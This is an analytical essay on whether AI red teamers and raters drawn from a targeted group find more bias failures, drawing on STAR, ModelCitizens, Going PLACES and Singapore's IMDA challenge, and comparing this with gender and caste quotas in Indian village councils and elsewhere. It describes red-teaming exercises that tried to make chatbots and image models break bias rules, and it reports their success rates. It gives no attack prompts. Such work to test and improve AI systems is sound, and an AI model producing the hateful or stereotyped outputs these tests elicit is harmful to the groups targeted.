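### What STAR found

STAR, a Google DeepMind project, tested both claims. Its 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each red teamer received a rule that the chatbot was supposed to follow. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group, defined by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks on each target group were carried out by its members and the rest by outsiders.

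Another pool of 286 people, many of whom were also red teamers, rated the resulting conversations. Raters normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison. Group members alone rated 59% of the conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated the remaining 17%.

| Result in STAR | Members of the target group | Outsiders | p-value |
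|---|---|---|---|
| Raters marked the hate-speech rule as broken | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters marked the stereotype rule as broken | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Red teamers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Red teamers got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Matched raters were clearly stricter about hate speech. For stereotypes, the gap of 3 percentage points was not significant, but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The true gap could be nearly 10 points, so STAR doesn't show that matching matters less for stereotypes than for hate speech.

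The paper's figures for both rules combined are inconsistent. In-group raters marked a rule as broken in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the text gives 30% and the main table gives 39%. Both figures conflict with the outsiders' rate of 41% for each rule separately, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of its components. An appendix has the same problem, combining rates of 40% and 41% into 38%. The 30% is probably an error, because a 15-point gap in a sample this large would give a p-value far below the reported 0.01. If the separate rates are right, the combined gap is about 4 points.

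Weidinger and colleagues also read a sample of the raters' explanations. In-group raters more often objected when the chatbot alluded to the group without naming it, or when it repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot failed to disagree. They were also more likely to cite a refusal or a disclaimer as a reason for clearing the chatbot. The two sets of raters partly noticed different things, so replacing one with the other could miss some failures and catch others.

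The arbitrators, who gave a third rating when two raters strongly disagreed, also belonged to the target group. They usually found something to agree with on each side. Some disagreements had little to do with identity. For example, raters differed on whether a story about people overcoming discrimination "promotes" the stereotypes it describes. Recruiting different raters would not settle what that word means.

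Matching also limited what the project could test. The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they had planned, so they collected fewer attacks about those groups. A strict matching rule is more likely to leave smaller groups under-tested.

### Stricter raters and better raters

The 9-point gap in STAR could mean that matched raters caught more hate speech or that they raised more false alarms. STAR had no independent record of which conversations were hateful, so the gap doesn't show which raters judged more accurately.

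*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) comes closer to testing accuracy, because the people who wrote the posts had labelled their own emotions. Annotators from a writer's own group matched those labels better than outsiders did. They had higher recall, meaning they found more of the emotions the writers reported. Comparisons of individual annotators showed no significant difference in precision, the share of an annotator's labels that were correct. This supports the idea that shared background helps people read a text, although recognising a writer's sadness is a different task from judging a chatbot's prejudice.

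Group loyalty can also make people stricter. In an experiment described in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination saw equivalent comments aimed at their own side or the other. They flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of the abuse aimed at the other. They also flagged 2.8% of comments that merely criticised their own side, compared with 0.4% of those that criticised the other. The groups were defined by opinion, so the result may not carry over to race or gender. But the gap in flagged abuse, about 6 points, was not far from STAR's, and it appeared without either side having special knowledge of insults.

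In some cases, matched raters are more lenient. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate the toxicity of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but they rated posts about Asians as less toxic.

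The results may differ from STAR's partly because the raters were asked a different question. STAR's raters judged whether a chatbot had broken a rule, whereas Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Raters from outside the group had to guess how its members would feel, and may have overestimated the toxicity of posts about groups they think of as frequent targets. A developer who used matched raters for this task would remove fewer posts about Black people and more about Asian people. If members of those groups want moderation to follow their own judgments, both changes would be improvements, so the number of extra flags is a poor measure of what matching achieves.

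Suvarna and colleagues stress that members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Much of that could be chance, because each verdict rested on only three people. Agreement between individual raters averaged about 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha. Averaging three ratings raises the expected correlation between two panels to

3 × 0.36 / (1 + 2 × 0.36) ≈ 0.63.

About 40% of posts counted as toxic. If the averages roughly follow a bell curve, two panels drawn from the same population would then disagree on about 27% of posts. The overall disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence of a difference between members and outsiders. The direction of the differences is better evidence, because chance alone would not consistently make outsiders stricter about one group and more lenient about another.

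*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs that some members of a group have reclaimed. It makes a version of the essentialism objection, arguing that comparing insiders with outsiders assumes that insiders agree. For example, one gay rater may find a reclaimed word affectionate while another finds it painful.

### Recruiting for experience or asking about it

STAR's matched raters saw a notice saying that judging harm to a group is "best done by people who belong to that group". The notice also named the groups they seemed best suited to speak for. If the mismatched raters saw no such notice, the difference between matched and mismatched raters may be partly due to the notice rather than their backgrounds.

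An experiment in *Activating the Annotator* suggests that a reminder can matter more than recruiting people with direct experience of a topic. Participants recruited for that experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than the others did, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61).

The researchers also had some participants, with and without direct experience, talk to a chatbot about their relationship to the topic before they started. The chatbot turned each conversation into a short first-person account, which the participant could reread while rating. Average harm ratings were 3.12 out of 5 in this group and 2.78 among participants who went straight to the task. The difference was larger among participants not recruited for their experience.

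The conversation may have led participants to think the researchers wanted them to find harm. The researchers reply that people following the same cue should have agreed more, yet agreement fell from an already very low 0.11 to 0.07. That is some evidence against the objection, but agreement could also fall if people responded to the cue to different degrees. The posts were also written to be ambiguous and to divide readers by experience, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material. Still, a developer who recruits matched raters and then gives them a checklist may get little of the knowledge it recruited them for.

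### Whether members of a group find more failures

Of these projects, only STAR directly compared matched red teamers with outsiders, and it found no clear advantage for the matched group. They broke the rule they had been told to attack slightly less often than outsiders did, and given the p-value, their true advantage is unlikely to exceed about 3 percentage points. They were 6 points ahead on breaking any rule, with a plausible range from about 1 point behind to 13 points ahead.

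Success rates don't show whether members of a group find different failures than outsiders do. Suppose insiders and outsiders each succeed in 30 attacks out of 100, but ten of the insiders' successes expose a stereotype that no outsider thought to test. A developer without insiders would have missed that stereotype. Researchers could check for this in STAR's data by sorting the successful attacks by the stereotype they exposed and counting the stereotypes that only insiders found.

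The best evidence of different failures comes from image generators. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, choosing cities outside the usual technology centres. Over 12 weeks, 524 people submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs they considered harmful.

Many of the failures fell outside the categories on the submission form, and an outsider could miss any of the following examples. A request for Indian children greeting their elders respectfully produced an image of a child shaking hands, where the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet. The goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of a veena, and requests for the festival of Diwali produced scenes from Holi. In Nigeria, some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft.

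Rastogi and colleagues compared their local collection with Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge that used the same interface and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both. This small overlap is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because people writing freely seldom produce identical sentences. References to particular cultures appeared in 74% of prompts in the online challenge and 58% in the local collection, but those in the local collection covered a wider range of subjects, including food, ritual and law.

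The groups also differed in more than location. The local participants attended workshops, had supervisors who checked their submissions, and received regular encouragement to draw on their own surroundings. As with the conversations in *Activating the Annotator*, this encouragement may explain part of the result. Giving outsiders the same workshops and supervision would have separated the effect of location from the effect of that support.

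Matching puts more strain on red teamers than on raters, because red teamers must provoke the insults as well as read them. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to test chatbots for the widespread prejudice against people like them. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. No outsiders tried the same task, so the success rate can't show whether the participants' experience helped.

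After 45 minutes, the participants' distress had risen by about one standard deviation and their regard for their group had fallen by about half a standard deviation. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though screening had excluded applicants with signs of trauma. The participants also valued the work, and 14 wanted more time. In Punjab, one of the regions in Rastogi and colleagues' project, about 39% of students used the project's counsellor. If matched red teamers are no better at breaking an assigned rule, a developer needs another reason to ask them to accept this distress, such as finding new kinds of failure, as happened in Ghana and India.

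### Fifty people and four fifths of the attacks

A developer can fill a quota for red teamers from the group at risk and still get very little data from them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 each, compared with 28 for each of the others.

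The researchers could not study whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks, because they had collected the data anonymously. Only 115 workers answered a separate demographic survey. Ten were Black, two were over 65 and one was Hispanic. The answers do not show whether any of them were among the prolific 50.

Suppose a developer had reserved 10% of the places for a group, or 32 of the 324 workers. Those 32 would supply about 2% of the attacks if none of them were prolific, and nearly 18% if ten were. Even if the prolific workers were spread across groups by chance, the group's share would fall below 6% or rise above 14% in about one pool out of five. In practice, people with spare time and fast connections can do more paid tasks, so the spread would not be left to chance alone.

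The online image challenge had a similar problem. Rastogi and colleagues found that a large part of its data was unlike anything in their own collection, and that most of this part came from one submitter. The apparent difference between the two populations was therefore partly due to one person's habits.

Developers can control shares of the data directly by limiting how much each person submits. The two Indian universities in Rastogi and colleagues' project gave participants fixed pay and weekly quotas, while the universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt. A limit may exclude good attacks, because the most prolific red teamers may also be among the most skilled. One excellent red teamer can find many faults, and she needs no limit if finding faults is the only aim. But if the attacks become training data, as they did at Anthropic, her choices can outweigh those of a whole group.

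### From a failure found to a model changed

Matching affects users only if a developer accepts the flagged output as a failure, changes the model or its filters, and checks that the change worked. STAR ended at the labeling stage. Weidinger and colleagues report a more sensitive test of a chatbot, but they don't report a comparison between a model retrained on matched labels and one retrained on outsiders' labels. A developer could collect the stricter ratings and then lose the difference by averaging them with the rest, or decide that failure rates of 50% and 41% call for the same repair.

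Ganguli and colleagues used red teamers' choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model and then new chatbots, the largest of which was harder to attack than earlier versions. Red teamers' judgments can therefore affect the replies users get, but this project lacked usable demographic records. Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers rather than chatbots on in-group labels, and these classifiers predicted the labels better than existing moderation tools did.

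Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, also relied on cultural insiders. In late 2024, it brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to test four models for biases that might appear in everyday use. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the participants flagged 2,209 replies, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased.

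Participants first listed the prejudices that mattered in their countries. Indian participants chose caste, which a widely used American test of bias leaves out, and Vietnamese participants chose prejudice against the young. Often, only people with local knowledge could recognise the failures they found. In a dialogue among three Singaporean prisoners, one model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Another reply, in Hindi, included the guess that a neighbour whose cooking smelled bad must come from Uttar Pradesh.

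Annotators accepted 67% of the flagged replies in regional languages but only 49% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign, though an uncertain one, that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English. But an annotator from each country scored the regional-language replies, while staff connected with IMDA scored the English ones, which also concerned all nine countries. Local annotators may have recognised biases that the staff in Singapore missed, or they may have been stricter. If each country's annotator had also scored that country's English replies, the results would have shown how much of the gap came from the difference in judges.

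IMDA planned to use the results to build benchmarks and automated tests. Its report describes no change to any of the four models. Anthropic, Meta and others took part, so the specialists' knowledge may have reached developers in other ways, but there is no published comparison of a model before and after the exercise.

Companies may rarely seek such knowledge in their routine testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) covers interviews with 22 red teamers, none of whom reported working on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

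Singapore held another challenge in 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. It tested whether apps built on language models leak confidential data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026), so its results can't show whether the biases found in 2024 have become less common.

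## Seats reserved for women

Research on red teaming has not compared a model built with a group's members to the same model built without them. Indian village councils allow a similar comparison for women in politics, because officials used a mechanical rule to decide which councils had to be led by a woman.

### The council and its head

The 73rd Amendment to India's constitution, which took effect in 1993, required the states to give elected village councils more control over public spending. Each council covers about 10,000 people in five to 15 villages. It builds and repairs wells, roads and public buildings, and it identifies the households that should receive welfare. Most of the money comes from the state, but the council has wide freedom in spending it. Voters elect the councillors, who then choose a head, or pradhan, from among themselves.

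The council decides by majority vote, and the head has no veto. But she is the only full-time member, and she holds the office hours at which villagers bring requests. According to *Influencing the Provision of Social Services through Mandated Female Representation in Policymaking*, an evidence summary by the research centre J-PAL, she has significant control over the council's final decisions.

The amendment set aside a third of council seats and a third of headships for women. According to *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo 2004), officials chose the headships from lists of councils ordered by a serial number that was older than the reform. Councils whose headships were already reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes were listed separately. On each list, officials reserved the headship of the first council for a woman, then the fourth, the seventh and so on. At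 the next election they were to start from the second council.

Serial numbers are unrelated to what villagers want, so the choice of which councils to reserve was as good as random. In Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, Chattopadhyay and Duflo used the rule to reconstruct the whole list of reserved councils, which confirms that officials followed the rule.

### What women heads built

In 2000, the researchers surveyed 161 councils in Birbhum, 54 of which had headships reserved for women. In two randomly chosen villages per council, they asked 10 to 20 residents to draw a map of the local facilities and say which ones the council had built or repaired since the 1998 election. In 2002, they collected the same information in 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer and drier district in Rajasthan. Forty of these hamlets had a reserved headship.

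To find out what women and men wanted, the researchers recorded the requests villagers had brought to the council in the previous six months. Making a request takes effort, so people presumably ask for things that matter to them. Women made about the same mix of requests whether or not the position of council head was reserved for a woman, which suggests that this measure of their preferences did not depend on who was in charge.

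| Type of public works | Share of women's requests | Share of men's requests | Outcome with a reserved headship | Outcome elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 23.8 works per village | 14.7 |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | 41% of villages had good roads | 23% |
| Education, West Bengal | 6% | 12% | 67% of councils had an informal school | 82% |
| Irrigation, West Bengal | 4% | 20% | 3.0 works per village | 3.4 |
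| Drinking water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 7.3 works per hamlet | 4.7 |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | 90% of hamlets had good roads | 98% |
| Irrigation, Rajasthan | 2% | 4% | 0.88 works per hamlet | 0.90 |

In both districts, women collect the drinking water, and they asked for it more often than men did. Villages with headships reserved for women had over 50% more drinking-water works than villages without them.

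The results for roads are even more informative, because they went in opposite directions in the two states. In West Bengal, where women supply most of the labour for road works, women asked for roads more often than men did, and the roads were better under women heads. In Rajasthan, where men travel to find work and women rarely go far, men asked for roads more often, and the roads were worse under women heads. If women heads had just been more energetic than men, roads should have improved in both states.

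The difference of 6 percentage points between women's and men's requests for roads in West Bengal could be due to chance, though. With 334 requests from women and 166 from men, its standard error is about 4 points if each request counts as independent. The difference of 14 points for drinking water is much too large to be due to chance.

Irrigation in West Bengal didn't fit the pattern. Men asked for it five times as often as women, so women heads should have built less of it, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 2.8 fewer works per village to 2.1 more, so women heads may have cut irrigation sharply without the survey detecting it.

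The policies moved in the direction women had requested, which is evidence of congruence as well as responsiveness. The survey doesn't show how close the councils came to the amounts women wanted. It also relies on the women who made requests. In West Bengal, women had made requests in only 11% of villages without a reserved headship, while men had in practically all of them. Women who overcame the obstacles to speaking up may have had stronger or more unusual preferences than their neighbours.

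Women heads differed from men in ways besides sex. In West Bengal, they were on average eight years younger and had nearly three years less schooling. None had been head before, and 46% were below the poverty line, compared with 28% of the other heads. Any of these differences might have affected what they built.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo therefore compared the women with men who shared some of their disadvantages. One comparison used councils where the quota had kept the previous head from standing again, so the men were also new to the job. Another used men whose headships were due to be reserved at the next election. A third covered only headships reserved for Scheduled Castes or Tribes, where the men were also mostly newcomers and no richer than the women. The difference in drinking-water works was between 8 and 11 per village in all three comparisons, close to the original 9, although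 the smaller samples made each estimate less precise.

### How much the head's own preference counts

In the standard economic model of elections, which goes back to Anthony Downs, candidates promise what the voter in the middle wants and then deliver it, so the winner's sex makes no difference to policy. Chattopadhyay and Duflo start instead from a citizen-candidate model, in which ordinary citizens decide whether to stand and can't make binding promises. Voters expect the winner to do what she prefers, so they choose among candidates on that basis.

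The researchers add the pressure that a head faces once she is in office:

policy = α × what the head wants + (1 − α) × what the local elite wants

Here α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the head's power. The second term can also stand for the village meetings that are supposed to keep a head in check. In West Bengal, women made up only 7% of those attending when the headship wasn't reserved, so the researchers assume that pressure from the meetings favours men's priorities.

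Suppose a council divides its budget between irrigation and drinking water. A woman head wants to spend 20% on irrigation, a man wants to spend 70%, and the local elite wants 80%. If α is 0.5, the woman spends 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50% on irrigation and the man spends 75%, so reserving the headship for a woman moves 25% of the budget. If α is 0.1, she spends 74% and he spends 79%, so the reservation moves only 5%, even though each head's preferences are unchanged. The change always equals α times the difference between what the two heads want.

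Reserving the headship can even help the average man. If the voter in the middle wants to spend 50% on irrigation, a woman head with α at 0.5 gives him exactly that, because the elite pulls her towards the centre, whereas it pulls a male head further away.

The model also shows how reserving the headship for a woman could leave women worse off. Standing for office is harder for women than for men, since many families in these districts disapprove of women working outside the home, let alone campaigning. Suppose a woman wants no irrigation at all, and finds standing as bad as seeing 10% of the budget go to the wrong purpose. With α at 0.5, she stands, because winning would let her cut irrigation from the elite's 80% to 40%. With α at 0.1, she could only cut it to 72%, too little to make standing worthwhile. If no woman stands, the elite gets its full 80%, which is slightly worse for women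 than the 79% they would have got under a man.

In practice somebody always stands, but she may be a front for others. Villagers have a name for such a head, a "shadow pradhan".

### Acting on requests or on her own wishes

Women heads might have built more wells because they listened to women, or because they wanted wells themselves. Chattopadhyay and Duflo tested this by comparing villages. If women heads were acting on women's requests, they should have favoured roads, for example, more in villages where women had asked for them than in villages where women hadn't.

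Once the researchers accounted for what women wanted across the district, a request from the women of a particular village had no additional effect under a woman head. In Rajasthan, the estimated effect was negative. Women heads were also no more likely than men to act on requests in general. The researchers conclude that women heads served women better because they shared women's preferences.

The evidence from West Bengal is thin, because the researchers recorded men's requests in only 48 places. A head who lives nearby may also know what other women need without a formal request, so the test can't fully separate her own wishes from her knowledge of theirs. But the results from Rajasthan support the conclusion, because policies there changed when the headship was reserved even though women were no more likely to make requests or attend meetings.

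### Seats without the headship

West Bengal at first reserved ordinary council seats for women, but not the position of council head. From 1993, only women could stand for a third of the seats on each council, and women won 36% of all seats at that year's election. Councillors still chose the heads, and they chose women in only 196 of 3,324 councils, or 6%. If they had chosen without regard to sex, about 1,200 heads would have been women.

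Reserving a third of the seats for women led to far fewer than a third of the headships going to women. Observers considered the experiment a disappointment, because they thought only the headship brought real power. They based this judgment on the number of women heads, so it doesn't show whether the additional councillors had any influence on wells or roads. In 1998, the state began reserving headships too. Even then, women won only 6.5% of Birbhum's unreserved headships.

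Spain has used a weaker quota that applies to candidates instead of seats. Since 2007, women and men must each make up at least 40% of a party's candidates for the local council, with at least two of each sex in every group of five places on the list. The rule first covered municipalities with more than 5,000 inhabitants, and from 2011 those with more than 3,000. *Can Gender Quotas in Candidate Lists Empower Women?* (Bagues and Campa, 2020) compares municipalities just above these thresholds with those just below them over three elections, because municipalities of almost the same size should be alike apart from the quota.

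The quota raised women's share of candidates by about 8 percentage points, but their share of councillors rose by only 4 points from roughly a third. Parties put many of the additional women in the last two places of each group of five, where they were less likely to win a seat. The researchers found no significant increase in women mayors or party leaders.

They also used a survey of 57,000 residents to sort public spending into areas that worried women more, areas that worried men more, and neutral ones. The share spent on women's priorities was about 1 percentage point higher under the quota (margin of error from −0.7 to 3.2 points), so there was no clear effect.

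But the quota added very few women. These councils have 11 or 13 members, so an increase of 4 percentage points is about half a seat. If replacing an all-male council with an all-female one would redirect 50% of the budget, and influence is proportional to numbers, then an increase of 4 points would redirect 2%, well within the margin of error. The study shows that this quota achieved little, but it can't show how a much larger number of women would have spent the money.

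The additional councillors may also have had little freedom. Spanish voters choose a whole party list and can't reorder the names. A councillor's chance of re-election depends mostly on where the party leader puts her on the next list, and only the candidate at the top can become mayor. Bagues and Campa suggest that women who enter such a hierarchical system at the bottom may be unable to affect its decisions.

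Evidence from Bavaria, which Bagues and Campa discuss, suggests that even a small number of women can change policy. Hessami and Baskaran (2019) found that one additional woman on a local council sped up the expansion of public childcare. Women councillors also became more likely to speak, and councils discussed childcare more often. Some political scientists argue that women change policy only when they reach a critical mass, meaning enough members to form alliances and alter how the group works. But a single member can put a neglected subject on the agenda, as Senator Moseley-Braun did with the Confederate flag.

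### When women heads made no difference or did worse

Other studies of India's reserved headships have been less encouraging than Chattopadhyay and Duflo's. In *Tokenism or Agency?*, Ban and Rao (2008) used the random assignment of headships in South India to test the common complaint that elites fill the reserved posts with powerless women. They found no evidence for it, since the women heads ranked toward the upper end of quality among women. But overall, these women performed no differently from male heads.

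That average combines places with different results. Women did better than men where they had more political experience and where upper castes were less dominant, so they must have done no better, and perhaps worse, elsewhere. These local conditions mattered much less for male heads. The model would predict a similar pattern if experience and a weaker elite give a woman head a higher α.

Many Indians believe that husbands govern through wives elected to reserved seats. Chauchard, Brulé and Heinze note that officials, including several prime ministers, have repeated this complaint about "pradhan patis" (husbands of heads). They argue that the architects of the reservations mainly wanted to keep male elites in control. In their account, the reforms drew women and lower castes into local politics mainly as voters and gave them as little power as possible as representatives.

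In the Birbhum survey, 43% of women in reserved headships said their spouse helped them with the job, compared with 13% of other heads, which gives some support to the worry about husbands. But if husbands had made all the decisions, the reserved councils should have built what men asked for. The additional drinking-water works suggest the women's own preferences had at least some weight.

*Impact of Political Reservations in West Bengal Local Governments on Anti-Poverty Targeting* (Bardhan, Mookherjee and Parra Torrado, 2010) used household surveys covering 1998 to 2004 to examine whether benefits such as subsidised loans, housing and pensions reached landless, low-caste and female-headed households. Reserving the headship of a local government for a woman was associated with significantly worse targeting within villages.

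This result is compatible with Chattopadhyay and Duflo's because the two studies measured different things. A new well serves every woman who lives near it, whereas a subsidised loan goes to one household. A woman head may want more wells, as other women do, and still have little control over which families get the loans. She may also share other women's views about water without sharing a landless woman's views about who deserves help. A quota for women doesn't guarantee representation for women who are disadvantaged in other ways.

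### Mayors in American cities

Many American mayors can propose, change and veto the city budget, while Indian village heads have limited formal powers, so a mayor's sex might matter more than a village head's. Ferreira and Gyourko (2011) tested this in *Does Gender Matter for Political Leadership?*, using data on more than 5,500 mayoral elections in 575 cities between 1950 and 2005.

No quota determined which cities had women mayors, so the researchers compared cities where a woman narrowly beat a man with cities where a woman narrowly lost to one. The winner's sex in such close elections is almost a matter of luck, so the two sets of cities should be alike in other ways. The researchers confirmed that they were similar in population, income and other characteristics before the election.

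In the study, electing a woman as mayor had no significant effect on the size of city government, how it divided its spending and staff, or crime. Under a woman mayor, revenue per person was an estimated 0.3% higher and taxes per person 1.5% lower, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Policies did not diverge in later years either. Some estimates, especially those for particular types of city employee, were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

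Ferreira and Gyourko suggest that American cities have little room to redistribute money because they compete with one another, and that mayors may follow the voter in the middle. In the Indian model's terms, α can be low even for a mayor with strong legal powers if voters and rival cities constrain her. Ferreira and Gyourko also suggest that women who rise slowly without a quota may find it harder to change policy.

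The prospect of re-election may explain part of the difference from India. American women mayors in the study had a good chance of winning again and a larger incumbency advantage than comparable men. In the Rajasthan sample, no woman who had held a reserved headship won again once the reservation moved elsewhere. A woman with no prospect of re-election may feel freer to follow her own preferences. Chattopadhyay and Duflo's comparison with men who were also due to lose their posts can't settle this, because it doesn't show what the same women would have done with a realistic hope of re-election.

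### Which conditions separate the cases

In the model, a change of leader has little effect if either α or the difference in preferences is small. West Bengal in the 1990s shows most clearly how much the office matters, because the voters were the same under both of its quotas. Reserving only council seats for women hardly changed who led the councils, but when headships were reserved too, the leaders changed and so did the public works.

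Among other differences between American mayors and Indian heads, the gap between women's and men's preferences seems to be smaller in the United States. Ferreira and Gyourko cite surveys in which women felt about 3% more warmly than men towards the police and 5% more warmly towards welfare programmes. These scales aren't comparable with Indian villagers' requests, but they don't suggest a disagreement as concrete as the one over wells and irrigation. Spain had modest differences in preferences, strong party control and few additional women, any of which could explain the lack of an effect. Bagues and Campa give the smaller preference gap and the lower office as reasons their result differs from India's.

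The findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In *Female Political Representation and Substantive Effects on Policies*, a review of this research, Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca (2020) conclude that more women in office led to better public services in developing countries, especially in health and education. In rich countries it did not change overall patterns of spending, but newer studies have found changes in debates and in specific policies such as childcare. Budget totals can miss changes like these, since a city could move money from one kind of park to another without changing its total spending on parks. Researchers who counted wells in India could detect changes that American and Spanish budget categories might have hidden.

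A more recent review, *Cuotas de género, contexto y representación sustantiva* (Khan, 2025), likewise concludes that having more women in parliament helps advance women's interests, but that the gains are not universal and depend heavily on context. Results from one country are therefore a poor guide to a quota's effects in another, unless the office and the disagreement are similar.

### Estimating α for annotators

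The Indian results suggest that annotators' lack of constituents is a less serious weakness in the analogy with politicians than it seemed. Women village heads apparently improved the water supply because they wanted the same things as other local women, without paying special attention to those women's requests. Annotators could represent their group in the same way if their own preferences are typical of it. However, unlike a village head who uses the wells she builds, an annotator may never use the model she helps to train.

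A quota for annotators resembles West Bengal's first quota, which reserved council seats, more than its second, which reserved headships. Like a councillor, each additional annotator contributes a small share of the judgments, and somebody else decides how to use them. Demographic matching is closer to a reserved headship, because members of the group supply all the judgments on particular items. Critical mass may also matter more for annotators than it did in Bavaria, since an outvoted annotator usually can't raise a neglected subject in discussion.

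A developer could learn what a group wants from users' complaints instead of from the annotators, much as Chattopadhyay and Duflo used villagers' requests. Suppose patronising health advice accounts for 20% of older users' complaints and 8% of younger users', while both groups complain equally often about wrong dates. If adding older annotators gives older people more influence, the retrained model should improve more on patronising advice than on dates. If it improves equally on both, the new annotators may just be more careful. As in the villages, the people who complain may not be typical, so surveying other users would be a useful check.

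The developer can also estimate α before recruiting new annotators, by asking the current ones to rate some outputs by their own standards and similar outputs under the official guidelines. Suppose older annotators' ratings are 0.4 points higher than everyone else's when all use their own standards, but only 0.1 points higher under the guidelines. If the guidelines pull everyone towards one standard, as the local elite does in the model, α is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Raising older people's share of the pool from 10% to 30% would then raise the average rating by only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points, instead of the 0.08 points that their own opinions would produce.

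## Seats reserved for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes in India

About half the voters in an Indian village are women, so a woman who heads the council has many voters who may share her priorities. A legislator from one of India's historically excluded castes is in a weaker position, because most voters in the constituency usually belong to other castes.

The Scheduled Castes (SCs) are the castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable. The Scheduled Tribes (STs) are tribal peoples, many of whom live in remote areas. SCs make up about 16% of the population and STs about 8%. Since 1950, each group has had reserved seats in the national parliament and the state assemblies, roughly in proportion to its numbers. Only members of the group may stand for these seats, but everyone in the constituency votes.

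*From quotas to classrooms* (Owens, Upward and Vinod, 2026) explains how officials choose which constituencies to reserve. In the 1970s, Scheduled Castes (SCs) made up 22.6% of the population of Ropar, a district of Punjab with five constituencies. Since 0.226 × 5 is about 1, the district got one SC seat. Officials reserved the constituency with the highest proportion of SCs, which was 28.9%, so more than 70% of the people in Ropar's SC seat were not SCs.

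Scheduled Castes (SCs) are very rarely a majority in the seats reserved for them. Ahmed (2025), in *From Reservation to Transformation*, found an SC majority in only 13 of 3,514 state constituencies. Scheduled Tribes live closer together and are a majority in about half of their reserved seats, according to Pande (2002) in *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?*.

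The quotas have put Scheduled Caste (SC) politicians in office. In 1967, SC politicians held only four of the 2,723 unreserved seats in the state assemblies, and between 2008 and 2017 they held less than 1% of them. Ahmed cites Bhavnani (2017), who found that an SC candidate has almost no chance of winning a constituency once it stops being reserved.

### The Poona Pact

Under British rule, some seats had separate electorates, in which only Muslims could vote for Muslim representatives. At conferences on India's constitution between 1930 and 1932, the Scheduled Caste (SC) leader B. R. Ambedkar asked for a similar arrangement for SCs. In a column for Ideas for India, the political scientist Francesca Jensenius writes that Ambedkar wanted SC politicians to answer to SC voters alone, while Gandhi feared that separate electorates would divide SCs from other Hindus. Gandhi wanted to end the stigma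 of untouchability and bring SCs into the Hindu community.

In September 1932, Gandhi began a fast in prison to protest against separate electorates, and Ambedkar agreed to a compromise, the Poona Pact. The Scheduled Castes got reserved seats, including 18% of the general seats in the central legislature, but gave up separate electorates. Independent India kept the principle that voters of every caste elect the holders of reserved seats.

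A simple example shows what Ambedkar gave up. Suppose SCs are 25% of the voters in a reserved constituency, and two SC candidates stand. One promises to build wells in SC neighbourhoods first, and the other promises to spread them evenly. The first candidate wins 90% of SC voters and 35% of everyone else, which gives her

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 35% = 48.75%

of the vote. She loses, although nine in ten SC voters chose her. With a separate electorate, she would have won easily.

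As Gandhi wanted, the joint electorate also requires every party that hopes to win a reserved seat to find an SC candidate and persuade people of other castes to vote for her. Jensenius concludes that SC politicians therefore became "agents of their parties rather than agents of their group".

### Reserved jobs and welfare spending

State assemblies control much of the spending that affects poor people, so Pande tested whether reserved seats changed state policy. A state with a growing SC population might spend more on SCs to win their votes, whoever sits in the assembly. Pande therefore had to separate the influence of SC legislators from that of SC voters.

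A group's share of the population changes every year, but its share of reserved seats changes only at the first election after officials have revised the seats using new census figures. Two states where the Scheduled Caste population has grown equally can therefore have different numbers of Scheduled Caste legislators for several years. Pande used these delays to compare policies in 16 states between 1960 and 1992.

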